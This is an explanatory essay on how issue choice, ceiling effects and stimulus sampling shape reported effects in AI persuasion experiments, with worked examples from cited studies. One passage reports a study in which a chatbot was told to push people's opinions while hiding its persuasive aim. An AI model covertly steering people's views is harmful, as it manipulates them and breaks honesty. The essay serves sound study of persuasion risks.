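# Issue selection, ceiling effects and stimulus sampling in AI persuasion research

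## Where the issue enters an AI persuasion experiment

AI persuasion research measures how far people change their opinions after reading text written by an AI system or talking with one. The systems are nearly always large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the usual method, a survey experiment, researchers recruit people online, show an AI's arguments to a randomly chosen group of them, and then compare that group's opinions with those of the rest. Much of the interest comes from a worry that campaigns, governments or fraudsters could use cheap chatbots to shift opinion on a large scale, so readers tend to quote a result as a property of the AI, saying that a model moves people by a certain number of points.

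The AI has to argue for a position on some issue, and participants usually already have an opinion on it. An experiment on foreign aid and one on the death penalty can give different results even if they use the same model, instructions and kind of participants. For nearly every study in the field, it is fair to ask how much of the published effect is due to the AI and how much to the issues.

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024, describes an early and very simple version of the experiment. Participants rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated it again. The score was the second rating minus the first. Most later experiments kept this basic design and added a finer scale, a control group and often a live conversation.

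### One experiment, step by step

An *issue* is a subject, such as foreign aid, on which an experiment tries to change opinion. People can't agree or disagree with a subject, so researchers turn it into an *issue stance*, or claim, which is an exact statement that people can rate. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) used the stance "The U.S. SHOULD NOT decrease foreign aid spending." The wording determines which side the AI argues for. If the stance had been that the U.S. should decrease this spending, the AI would have argued the other way, and people who started near the top of the scale would have started near the bottom.

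Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three large British experiments on a common design that later studies have reused. With foreign aid put in as the issue, it goes like this:

1. A participant passes a short writing test and gives some details about herself. A computer then draws one issue for her at random, and she gets foreign aid.
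2. She rates the stance on a scale from 0 to 100. Her answer is her *baseline attitude*, how much she agrees before anyone has tried to persuade her.
3. She receives the *message*, which can be a fixed text or a conversation. In these experiments a conversation ran for two to ten turns, and on average for seven turns and nine minutes.
4. She answers the same questions again.
5. The researchers compare her group's average with the average of a control group, whose members had no persuasive conversation.

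The rating in step 2 usually combines several questions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) reused the design in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* and asked whether people oppose or support the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. They reverse-scored the second answer and averaged the three, so answers of 40, 55 and 45 become 40, 45 and 45, for a baseline attitude of about 43. They instructed their chatbot to win support for the stance, to push people who already agreed to agree "EVEN MORE", and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

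The *treatment effect* is the mean agreement of the people who got the message minus the mean agreement of the control group. Suppose both groups initially average 46 on foreign aid. Afterwards, the people who talked with the AI average 54 and the control group averages 47, so the effect is 54 − 47 = 7 percentage points. The first group rose by 8 points, but it would have risen by 1 without the AI, perhaps because people thought a little harder when they saw the question a second time.

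Before-to-after change can mislead by more than a point. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had a chatbot argue upwards with people who started below 40 and downwards with people who started above 60, and they warn that the overall change in such a design is no clean causal estimate of persuasion. It is easy to see why. Someone whose usual view is 45 may carelessly put the slider at 38, get a chatbot that argues for more support, and drift back to 45 without having taken in a word of it. Someone who slips to 62 gets the opposite chatbot and drifts back too. Both would count as persuaded. (Their actual finding, that a warning about AI persuasion roughly halves the change, compares people with and without the warning, so this problem does not touch it.)

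The control group's task varies between experiments. In the experiment with the foreign aid stance, the control group gave its opinion once, with no message and no earlier rating; random assignment is enough to make the groups comparable on average. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the control group saw an unrelated video or a blank page. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), it chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, and in *DeliberationBench* (2026) it chatted about travel. The travel chat was included because six of the twelve issues in that experiment concerned relations between people and chatbots, and merely talking with a chatbot might shift opinion on those.

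Anthropic had no such group. Instead, it had people read AI arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found that their ratings hardly moved. This seems a weak check, because people who are certain of a fact have little reason to waver between two ratings, whereas people with a half-formed view on foreign aid might well do so. Some opinions are steady, though. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment on a single question about feminism in which the control group's first and second answers correlated at 0.94. People therefore largely kept their order relative to one another, but the correlation would be just as high if everyone had moved up five points, so comparing averages is still necessary.

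Two further terms, *salience* and *polarization*, describe the issue itself. Salience is how much public attention an issue gets. Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, distinguish it from how important the issue is to one person. Foreign aid may have low salience in most American elections and still matter a great deal to a nurse who once worked in a refugee camp. They asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues, and about 70 percent of the variation was within individuals, who cared about some issues much more than others, a difference that a public average mostly hides. Polarization is how far apart opposing groups, usually parties, stand on the issue. If Democrats average 62 on the foreign aid stance and Republicans 34, the gap is 28 points. An issue is salient but not polarized when everyone follows it and the parties broadly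 agree.

### What "6 points" is an average of

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report a real figure of this kind in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, the published version of the study with the foreign aid stance. They estimated that a message from a language model of average size in their sample moved people 5.77 points towards its stance. The estimate is based on 25,982 American adults, 24 language models, 720 AI messages and 10 issue stances.

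Each participant dealt with one issue and read at most one message. A fifth were in the control group, three quarters read an AI message, and the rest read a human-written one. That gives roughly 520 control participants per issue and an average of 27 readers per AI message. The effect of 5.77 is therefore an average over people who changed their minds and people who didn't, over strong and weak messages, and over ten issues, and it may not match the effect on any one of the ten.

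The persuasive effect varies considerably between issues. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the standard deviation between issues at 2.32 points, using a statistical model that treats the ten issues as a sample from a larger population. If effects follow a bell curve, about two thirds of issues would have effects between 3.5 and 8.1 points. The standard deviation between language models was only 0.98 points after adjusting for model size, so the choice of issue made more difference than the choice among models of similar size. The standard deviation between messages was larger than both, at 3.42 points.

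Persuasive effects also vary between people. In the British experiments on conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 among those who had disagreed with the stance at the start. But a study with thousands of participants includes many who disagreed and many who didn't, so its average over people is fairly reliable for the population it recruits from. Its average over issues is less reliable, as the counts show.

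| Study | Participants | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI's Poker Face* | 616 | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 19,145 | 2 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, single messages | 25,982 | 10 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against expert humans (attitude experiments) | 4,055 | 10 |
| Orchinik and Rand, second experiment | 1,216 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 3,832 | 28 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 | 60 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations | 76,977 | 707 |

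The 707 issues in the last row are a rare exception. The other experiments recruit thousands of people but usually cover only a handful of issues.

### The same persuader on two issues

A hypothetical example shows how this affects a study's headline result. A chatbot argues for a stance on foreign aid and a stance on the death penalty. It moves people 10 points on foreign aid, which most of them have thought little about, and 2 points on the death penalty, because they made up their minds about it years ago. Suppose these are the true effects, with no error.

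A research team that gives half its participants each issue reports (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 points. Nobody in the experiment faced an issue on which the effect was 6. More generally, if a share *s* of the participants gets the death penalty, the headline is

2*s* + 10(1 − *s*) = 10 − 8*s*.

If a quarter of participants discuss the death penalty, the average effect is 8 points, and if three quarters do, it is 4. Suppose two teams each test this chatbot on ten issues, with equal numbers of people on every issue. One team uses eight issues with the same effect as foreign aid and two with the same effect as the death penalty, and reports 8.4 points. The other does the reverse and reports 3.6. A reader comparing the two papers will conclude that the first team's chatbot was more than twice as persuasive, even though both teams tested the same one.

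Adding participants narrows the margin of error, but the estimate still describes only an even mix of foreign aid and the death penalty. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr observed before the conversations. With 1,000 people in the treatment group and 1,000 in the control group, split evenly between the two issues, the headline estimate of 6 points has a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.2 points. With 10,000 in each group, the margin falls to 0.7.

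In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues tested four models on two issues and measured how much the share of people taking the chatbot's side rose relative to a control group. The average effect was 20.3 percentage points on college tuition for illegal immigrants and 13.6 on the minimum wage. The standard errors were below one point, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The issue may not fully explain it, though, because the chatbots argued a liberal position on immigration and a conservative one on the minimum wage. Still, a researcher summarizing these four models with one number could honestly have reported 20 points from the immigration issue, 14 from the minimum wage, or 17 from the average of the two.

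### Three problems

Opinion moves more easily on some issues than on others. In the single-message experiment, AI messages against affirmative action had a fairly small effect, and messages for privatizing veterans' healthcare had a much larger one. Researchers sometimes choose issues with this in mind. Anthropic preferred less polarized issues, such as rules for space exploration, because it expected opinions on them to be more malleable. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether disclosure protects people against a persuasive chatbot, using 60 issues on which an earlier experiment had found strong effects. Without any disclosure, their participants moved 12.6 points. Choosing those issues was reasonable for their purpose, but the result applies to issues of that sort. It is also a before-to-after change, with no control group for comparison.

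The scale can also limit how far people move. Someone who starts at 95 on the foreign aid stance can rise by at most 5 points, however good the argument. The distance to the end of the scale is their *headroom*. When too many people have too little headroom, the measured effect shrinks. Researchers call this a *ceiling effect*, or a *floor effect* when the message pushes downwards. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose starting attitudes were at the 25th percentile and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. They suggest that a lack of room among people who already agreed may partly explain the difference. A small average effect can therefore mean that people were hard to persuade, that the argument was weak, or that many people started near the end of the scale, and it isn't possible to determine which from the average alone.

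Finally, the effect on a few issues may differ from the average effect across all issues. In the same experiments, AI beat the human persuaders on all ten issues, by 3.0 points on one and by 9.6 on another. A study of any one of these issues would have got the direction right, but two studies of different issues could have reported leads that differed by a factor of about three. Most readers of such a study want to know the *typical effect*, the average of the treatment effects over a whole population of issues, such as every policy in current public debate. The average over ten hand-picked issues may be close to the typical effect or far from it, and recruiting another ten thousand people for the same ten issues will not reveal which.

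## How researchers pick a small set of issues

Few researchers draw their issues at random. Most choose them by hand from a longer list, and they usually give a reason, such as wanting issues on which opinions can still move or policies that voters care about. Each reason excludes some kinds of issue. The average will overstate the typical effect if people are easier to persuade on the chosen issues than on the rest, and understate it if they are harder to persuade.

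### New issues and heated ones

Anthropic's 2024 experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested no model later than Claude 3 Opus, but Anthropic explained its choice of issues unusually clearly. It chose 28 complex, emerging topics, including online content moderation, ethical guidelines for space exploration and the regulation of emotional AI companions, because it expected opinions to move more easily on topics the public had debated less. It wrote two opposing claims for each topic, 56 in all.

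If that reasoning is right, the filter raises the measured effect. Anthropic's data can't confirm this because the experiment included no long-debated issues for comparison.

Anthropic contrasted its topics with the "more divisive issues" of earlier work, including an early study of GPT-3. That study, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments from late 2022 on six policies: a ban on smoking in public places, an assault weapons ban, a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration. "Divisive" suits the assault weapons ban much better than the smoking ban, which Bai and colleagues themselves call less polarized. They say they wanted policies with both high and low polarization so that the result would generalize. To judge which team's description of the six policies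 is more accurate, a reader would need to see how far apart the parties stood on each.

Choosing only heated issues probably lowers the measured effect, since people have already heard most of the arguments and know their party's position. The AI messages in Bai and colleagues' experiments raised support by 3.6 points for the smoking ban and 1.8 for the assault weapons ban. This difference is only weak evidence for that explanation, because the two experiments also differed in the model, the length of the messages and the mix of Democrats and Republicans.

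Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also used controversial American issues. They tested whether AI persuades better when it tailors a message to the reader or engages the reader in an exchange, and neither method clearly beat a generic message. If controversial issues shrink every effect, they also shrink the differences between methods, which makes a null result like this one harder to interpret.

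A filter that lowers the effect isn't always a fault. An assault weapons ban is a hard test of whether AI can persuade people at all, and a two-point gain there is arguably more impressive than a larger one on space exploration. Neither kind of issue is enough on its own to show how much AI persuades people in general.

### Issues on which persuasion had worked before

The ten stances in the single-message experiment went through several rounds of selection. They come originally from ISideWith.com, a website with a large collection of popular American political issues. From there, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, took 24 policy issues and tested 48 persuasive messages on them. They wanted to know whether people become less receptive to an argument when the leader of their own party takes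 the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues then kept ten stances out of that study. Half of them were that the U.S. should:

- require people to work in order to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes;
- increase the privatization of veterans' healthcare;
- not ban solitary confinement for juveniles in prison;
- allow terminally ill patients to end their lives by assisted suicide;
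- abolish the electoral college, the body that formally elects the president.

Hackenburg and colleagues used three criteria to choose issues. People's views on each issue had to have shifted measurably in the earlier study. The average Democrat and the average Republican both had to hold fairly moderate views on it, so that neither party was already at one end of the scale. The set as a whole had to include both liberal and conservative stances, with some issues more polarized than others.

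The first criterion raises the measured effect, as a hypothetical pool of 24 issues shows. On 12 of them the true effect is 8 points and on the other 12 it is 2, so the typical effect in the pool is 5. An earlier experiment estimated each effect with a standard error of 1.5 points, and researchers now keep every issue with a statistically significant result, which here means an estimate above about 2.9. Practically all of the 8-point issues pass. A 2-point issue passes only if chance inflates its estimate enough, which happens about a quarter of the time, so roughly 3 of the 12 get through. The average true effect on the 15 surviving issues is

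(12 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 15 = 6.8 points,

over a third more than the typical effect in the pool.

Running a new experiment on the survivors solves only part of this problem. The three lucky issues, which looked like effects of nearly 4 points the first time, will now come out at about 2. But the nine issues that failed are gone, and no amount of new data on the other 15 will bring them back. In the real study, the size of the distortion depends on how many of the rejected issues failed this criterion and how many failed the others. (The 60 strong-effect issues that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used had met a stricter version of this criterion.)

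Requiring moderate party averages probably raises the effect too, because it leaves people room to move along the scale. It also removes the issues that divide the parties most. If "moderate" meant an average between 20 and 80, no issue with a party gap above 60 points could qualify. The "more polarized" issues in the set are therefore polarized only compared with other issues that met this criterion, and the set may omit the fiercest disputes in American politics.

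It is unclear whether requiring a political mix raises or lowers the persuasive effect. Six of the ten stances are ones conservatives usually hold, and the participants leaned liberal and Democratic, so many of them read a message against their own side. That could increase the effect, because they had further to move, or reduce it, because they were more inclined to resist.

Hackenburg and colleagues applied a similar filter to the human-written messages they used as a benchmark. They used ten messages, one per issue, all of which had persuaded people in the earlier study, but they did not pretest the AI messages. None of the 24 models significantly beat the human benchmark, though some might have if the human messages had also been untested.

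### Issues that somebody else wrote

Some recent experiments take their issues from outside persuasion research. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used real petitions from campaigning organizations because they needed issues on which British participants could act as well as state an opinion. The eight petitions in their first experiment included calls for proportional representation in parliament, an end to the suffering of mother pigs, protection for trees and the right to work for people seeking asylum.

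For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues kept six of the eight petitions and replaced the two on nuclear war and on banks that finance climate damage with petitions on economic inequality and care for disabled children. They wanted more high-salience issues, which they identified with the help of polling on what people consider the country's most important problems. Two of the six petitions they kept already counted as high-salience, so four of the eight in the new set did.

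This change should have reduced the effect if people are harder to persuade on salient issues, but the AI conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The larger effect doesn't refute the idea, because the second experiment also used newer models and strategies that the researchers had chosen to get people to act.

Existing petitions tend to favor popular causes, because organizations choose causes and word their requests to attract signatures. Few people would oppose a petition about trees, for example. Many participants therefore probably agreed before the conversation began, which left little room for their attitudes to rise but plenty of room for more signatures, since people who agree and have never been asked to sign are easy to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among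 people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Choosing popular causes may therefore reduce the effect on attitudes and increase the effect on signatures in the same experiment.

They also repeated their analysis with one issue left out at a time. The main results of the second experiment held. In the first experiment, participants could click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the organization, and the AI's effect on this task was no longer statistically significant when they removed the petition on child poverty. Leaving out issues in this way can reveal that a result depends on one of the eight chosen petitions, but it can't show how adding another petition would have changed the result.

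*DeliberationBench* takes its issues from Deliberative Polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions on policy, studies balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then answers the policy questions again. The researchers wanted to compare how opinions change after talking with an AI and after deliberation, so they could use only issues that a poll had already covered. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls, and the researchers used four of its largest American ones, from 2019 to 2023, which covered 65 proposals in total.

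*DeliberationBench* gives priority to recent polls and to subjects that had changed little since those polls, and then to relevance to current debate. It therefore leaves out immigration, where the relevant facts had changed, and includes many proposals about how chatbots should behave, although the researchers concede that these may not be of the highest priority in a democracy.

The selection may well favor issues on which people change their minds easily, though nobody chose them for that reason, because it drops a heated issue and adds many new ones. After people talked with an AI, their answers differed from their earlier ones by an average of 1.30 points out of 10 on the chatbot proposals and 0.94 on the other political proposals. But these figures count movement in either direction, so part of the gap between them could come from people answering unfamiliar questions less consistently.

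### The wording and the side

After choosing an issue, a researcher still has to choose the exact statement that people will agree or disagree with. Three of the proposals in *DeliberationBench* concern chatbots that use a person's past conversations to improve their service. The first would allow this even if the user doesn't know about it, the second only if the user knows, and the third only if the user knows and can delete the history. A list of issues would have one entry for all three, perhaps "personalization". But most people will probably start with low agreement on the first version and high agreement on the third, so an AI arguing for the first has much more room to raise agreement. A researcher could get a larger effect just by picking the first version, and could easily do so without meaning to.

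The choice of side can matter just as much. In the British conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger effect among people who had disagreed with the stance at the start. Suppose a chatbot moves those people by 15 points and everyone else by 4. If a share *d* of participants disagrees with the stance, the average effect is

15*d* + 4(1 − *d*) = 4 + 11*d*.

When 70 percent of participants disagree with the chatbot's stance, the effect is 11.7 points. If the same chatbot argues for the opposite stance, with which only the other 30 percent disagree, the effect is 7.3 points. If a study reports only one of these effects, its result depends on the popularity of the stance as well as the skill of the chatbot. If the chatbot instead argues each side with half of the participants, the average effect is 9.5 points. As long as nobody is neutral, this average is the same for any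 value of *d*, because the two shares of disagreement add up to one.

Anthropic's claims for and against each topic follow this principle, as do the politically balanced stances in the British experiments. The ten-stance set has only one stance per issue, so its small effect on affirmative action, for example, applies only to arguments against it. Arguments in favour might have had a larger or smaller effect.

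All the messages in Bai and colleagues' experiments argued for a policy, and Democrats tend to favour most of the six policies. On the smoking and assault weapons bans, the AI's effect was about 5 points larger for strong Democrats than for strong Republicans. Democrats may be easier to persuade in general, or people of either party may move more readily towards positions their own side already holds. Messages against the two bans would have helped separate these explanations.

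The same data also warn against assuming that an unpopular stance always produces a larger effect. People who already supported the bans moved somewhat more than people who did not, the reverse of the British pattern. Someone who started at 80 gained about 3 points more from an AI message than someone who started at 20. (The researchers had excluded people who started above 95, so the remaining supporters still had some room.)

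### What hand selection is good for

One advantage of choosing issues by hand is relevance. People who worry about AI persuasion worry about issues like immigration, healthcare and elections, and a random draw from a long list may land on questions that no campaign would spend money on. The petition study could not have used an arbitrary list of issues, because participants can only sign petitions that exist.

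Researchers can also read ten stances closely and test them in advance. A vague or confusing statement adds noise, and a person who misreads it may shift their answer in the wrong direction. Even carefully chosen stances can be worded awkwardly. For example, to agree that the U.S. should not ban solitary confinement for juveniles, a reader has to work through a double negative. Because the ten stances came from an earlier study, Hackenburg and colleagues at least knew roughly where Democrats and Republicans stood on each before they paid for 26,000 participants.

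Hand selection also avoids wasting those participants. That experiment aimed to compare models of different sizes, which is difficult on issues where nothing moves people much. Suppose one model is 20 percent more persuasive than another on every issue. Where the weaker model moves people 8 points, the gap is 1.6 points, and where it moves them 2 points, the gap is 0.4. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap requires about 3,800 people per model in the first case and about 61,000 in the second. A constant percentage is a plausible assumption. In the 2024 preprint of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues observed that larger models gained more on veterans' healthcare, where the average effect was large, than on affirmative action, where it was small, and suggested that the gains might be roughly proportional to the average effect.

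Choosing issues on which people's views were known to shift made sense for ranking models, but it makes the headline figure of 5.77 points harder to use. That figure is an average over issues that the researchers kept partly because persuasion had already worked on them, so it probably overstates what the same messages would have achieved across all 24 issues in the original pool.

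## Why opinion moves more on some issues than on others

The AI messages in the ten-issue experiment worked much better on veterans' healthcare than on affirmative action. Both stances are conservative and the same models wrote all the messages, so neither political direction nor the choice of models explains the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest salience as an explanation, since people may be more receptive on issues that get less public attention. But they didn't measure salience, and the two issues differ in many other ways. Americans have argued about affirmative action for decades, the parties take opposite sides on it, and many people see it as a matter of justice. Far fewer have thought much about who should run clinics for veterans. Any of these differences could make opinions on affirmative action harder to change.

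### Weak and strong priors

A *prior* is the opinion a person holds before the message arrives. A simple account of persuasion treats her new opinion as a weighted average of her prior and the position that the message supports:

new opinion = (1 − *k*) × prior + *k* × message.

Here *k* is the weight she gives the message, between 0 and 1. Subtracting the prior from both sides gives the distance she moves:

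movement = *k* × (message − prior).

Suppose she starts at 40 on a stance, and the message would justify a rating of 90 if it were all she knew. If she has a weak prior and *k* is 0.2, her new opinion is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50, so she moves 10 points. If she has a strong prior and *k* is 0.04, it is 0.96 × 40 + 0.04 × 90 = 42, so she moves 2. These match the hypothetical chatbot's effects on foreign aid and the death penalty, but here the message and starting point are the same in both cases, and only the strength of her prior differs.

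In a simple model, her prior rests on *n* facts, the message adds one more of equal value, and the message's weight is *k* = 1/(*n* + 1). That makes *k* 0.2 if she already had four facts and 0.04 if she had 24. The more general Bayesian version is *k* = σ²/(σ² + *s*²), where σ is her uncertainty about her own opinion and *s* is the uncertainty she attaches to the message. If σ is 10 points and *s* is 20, *k* is 100/500, or 0.2. If σ is only 4 points, *k* falls to about 0.04.

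The relative difference between issues shrinks when a conversation supplies many facts. With *m* new facts, *k* becomes *m*/(*n* + *m*). Ten facts would move the person with the weak prior 36 points and the person with the strong prior 15, a ratio of 2.4, compared with five for a single fact. Real conversations move people much less than this, because facts overlap and people doubt some of them. Still, a chatbot that supplies a lot of information should lose less of its persuasive effect on familiar issues than a short message does.

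Experiments that compared AI with expert humans give this account some support. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from an unrestricted AI and about 12 from one that had to write at human length and speed. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion. They also found that AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far either group moved in total. The claim counts also fit other explanations. A long list of claims may make a case look strong, or may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader finds convincing.

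Research on election campaigns provides better evidence on familiarity. In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) ran survey experiments in which people read statements about Joe Biden or Donald Trump during the 2020 American presidential race. Statements about Biden, whom voters knew less well, changed vote intentions more. Familiarity is a natural explanation because the race was equally salient and polarized for both men, but the statements about Biden may also have been better.

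Advertising experiments show a similar pattern. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that an average advertisement in 2020 moved vote choice by 0.8 percentage points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in races for lower offices, where voters usually know less about the candidates. The estimate for lower offices in 2018 was 2.3 points. The difference within 2020 is small, and the larger difference between years may be unrelated to familiarity.

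### Arguments that people have already heard

Participants may have come across the experiment's argument before, in a debate or a news article. Political scientists call this *pretreatment*. Suppose an argument moves people 10 points the first time they hear it and not at all after that. If 60 percent of participants have already heard it, the measured effect is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. The other 6 points are already in the control group's average, because 60 percent of its members moved before the experiment. On a new issue, where nobody has heard the argument, the measured effect would be 10 points.

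Guisinger and Saunders point out in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* that people in a control group already have opinions shaped by what they heard before the study. A small effect may therefore mean that an argument is weak, or that it has already persuaded nearly everyone it can. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how much arguments shape public opinion, though it hardly matters to a campaign deciding whether to repeat the argument.

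A person can be pretreated without having a strong prior, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who knows almost nothing about veterans' healthcare may have seen the one advertisement whose argument the AI repeats, while someone who knows a great deal about the death penalty may still meet an argument that is new to her. An AI that finds unfamiliar arguments should do well even on old issues if pretreatment is the main obstacle, but novelty will help much less if the obstacle is strong priors. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know which arguments each participant had already heard.

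### Party cues

A *party cue* is a signal of where a party or its leader stands. It can move opinion by itself, since many people reasonably trust their own side on questions they haven't studied. It might also make them less willing to listen to an argument from the other side, and this second effect would make polarized issues hard to move.

Suppose a message alone raises a person's agreement from 50 to 55, and her party leader's opposition alone lowers it from 50 to 42. If she treats the two as separate pieces of information, hearing both leaves her at 47. If the leader's opposition makes her ignore the message, she ends up at 42. Both results are below 50, but the message moves her 5 points in the first case and zero in the second.

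Guisinger and Saunders looked for such resistance in nine similar survey experiments on international issues, including climate change, the rise of China and the use of military force. Participants read a description of the issue, and some also read a view widely held by experts, attributed to a politically unaffiliated, Republican or Democratic expert. Where the parties' supporters were not far apart and much of the public did not yet share the experts' view, all three versions moved opinion, even among people of the opposite party. On polarized issues, people resisted the unaffiliated expert, and endorsements by partisan experts pushed the two sides further apart.

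The 24-issue study by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand supports the opposite view. They randomly varied whether about 4,500 American partisans saw an argument, and whether they learned that their party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite side. The leaders' positions influenced opinion, often more strongly than the arguments did. But the arguments worked about as well when the leader opposed them as when participants weren't told the leader's position, as in the version of the example where the person ends up at 47.

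The 24-issue study deserves more weight than Guisinger and Saunders on whether a cue blunts an argument, because it covered more issues and assigned the opposing cue at random. Guisinger and Saunders had to compare issues that were already polarized with issues that weren't. But most partisans already know where their leader stands on a polarized issue, so a reminder during an experiment may add little, and the experiment can't remove the effects of years of earlier party conflict.

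Partisanship does seem to matter when the chatbot itself seems partisan. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT had three rounds to persuade people of the consensus view among academic economists on a question they had answered differently. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved about 6 percentage points less when a model argued against their own party's side than when it argued for it. They had predicted no difference, their pilot had pointed the other way, and the result held only when they pooled all the conversations, so they ask for a replication before anyone relies on it.

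### Personal importance and moral conviction

Caring about an issue could make a person's opinion on it easier or harder to change. People who care about an issue tend to read and talk about it more, so they usually have stronger priors and have heard more of the arguments. They may also be more reluctant to give up their position. But they have more reason to pay attention to a long conversation, while someone who doesn't care may skim the message and learn nothing.

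Moral conviction is the sense that a position is a matter of right and wrong, rather than preference or practical judgment. It can make an opinion immovable even when the person knows very little about the issue. For example, one of the ten stances in the single-message experiment is about assisted suicide. Someone who believes that nobody may ever take a human life has no reason to change her rating after reading that the legal safeguards work well. In the formula, her *k* is close to zero for every practical argument, though it may be higher for a moral one. A researcher who knew only that she had read nothing about assisted suicide would wrongly expect her to be easy to persuade.

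### Salience is not polarization

Highly salient issues are often also polarized, which makes the explanations hard to separate. The examples below are rough judgments about the United States.

| Issue | Salience | Polarization | What should limit movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | High | High | Familiar arguments and party loyalty |
| Protecting Social Security pensions from cuts | High | Low | Familiar arguments |
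| Statehood for Washington, D.C. | Low | High | Party loyalty |
| Rules for space exploration | Low | Low | Little |

If an AI moved people easily on D.C. statehood but not on Social Security, familiarity would look more important than partisanship. Comparing gun control with space exploration can't show this, because gun control is both familiar and partisan, while space exploration is neither.

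The best-known contrast in AI persuasion research has this weakness. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in three national elections, and for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. All outcomes used a scale from 0 to 100.

| Contest and participants | Comparison | Effect (95% interval) |
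|---|---|---|
| U.S. president, 2,306 people | Pro-Trump AI against pro-Harris AI | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canadian election, 1,530 people | Pro-Poilievre AI against pro-Carney AI | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish president, 2,118 people | Pro-Nawrocki AI against pro-Trzaskowski AI | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Psychedelics, 193 people without extreme views | AI for "yes" against AI for "no" | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
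| Psychedelics, 99 strong opponents | AI for "yes" against control group | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Psychedelics, 209 strong supporters | AI for "no" against control group | 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9) |

The first four effects are gaps between people who talked with opposing chatbots, so they include movement in both directions. If the two chatbots in each pair were equally persuasive, each moved people about 1.4 points in the American presidential experiment and 11.4 on psychedelics. The last two effects compare one chatbot with a control group and need no halving. (The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that were free to use facts. Forbidding facts shrank the gap by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland.)

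Opinion moved roughly eight times as much on the obscure psychedelics ballot measure as on the presidential race, but differences other than obscurity may explain part of the gap. The psychedelics comparison covered 193 people without extreme views, while the presidential experiment included committed voters, many of whom may have had little room to move on the scale. A preference between two candidates also depends on many issues and impressions, and a single conversation addresses only some of them. The American race was also extremely polarized as well as salient.

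The strong opponents on psychedelics still moved 14.8 points, more than the average person without extreme views if the halving above is right. The updating formula can account for this because the opponents started further from the position the chatbot argued for. Suppose the opponents started at 5, the people without extreme views started at 50, and the chatbot argued for 90. Then *k* is 14.8/85, or about 0.17, for the opponents and 11.4/40, or about 0.29, for the others. In this example, the opponents gave the chatbot less weight but moved further. The strong supporters moved much less than the strong opponents, so the effect also depends on which side the AI takes.

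The results from the elections in Canada and Poland are harder to explain by salience alone. Both were major national contests, yet the opposing chatbots produced gaps more than three times as large as in the United States. Voters' familiarity with Trump, who was running for president for the third time, may explain part of the difference. A regression that included people's starting preference and the chatbot they talked with explained 94 percent of the variation in final preferences in the United States, compared with 80 percent in Canada and 79 percent in Poland. This is consistent with Americans having more settled views, although these percentages also rise when people's starting preferences are further apart.

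Lin and colleagues had the Canadian and Polish chatbots focus on the policy issue that each participant considered most important. They measured preference between candidates, so the results don't show whether participants changed their minds on the issue itself. A voter who cares about housing could keep the same opinion on housing policy and still decide that the other candidate has a better plan. In the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the paper's earlier title, a referee worried that people hold especially strong opinions on their top issues and suggested assigning a policy issue at random instead. Experiments that try to change a person's mind on her own core issue test more directly whether personal importance makes people harder to persuade.

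### Studies with several topics

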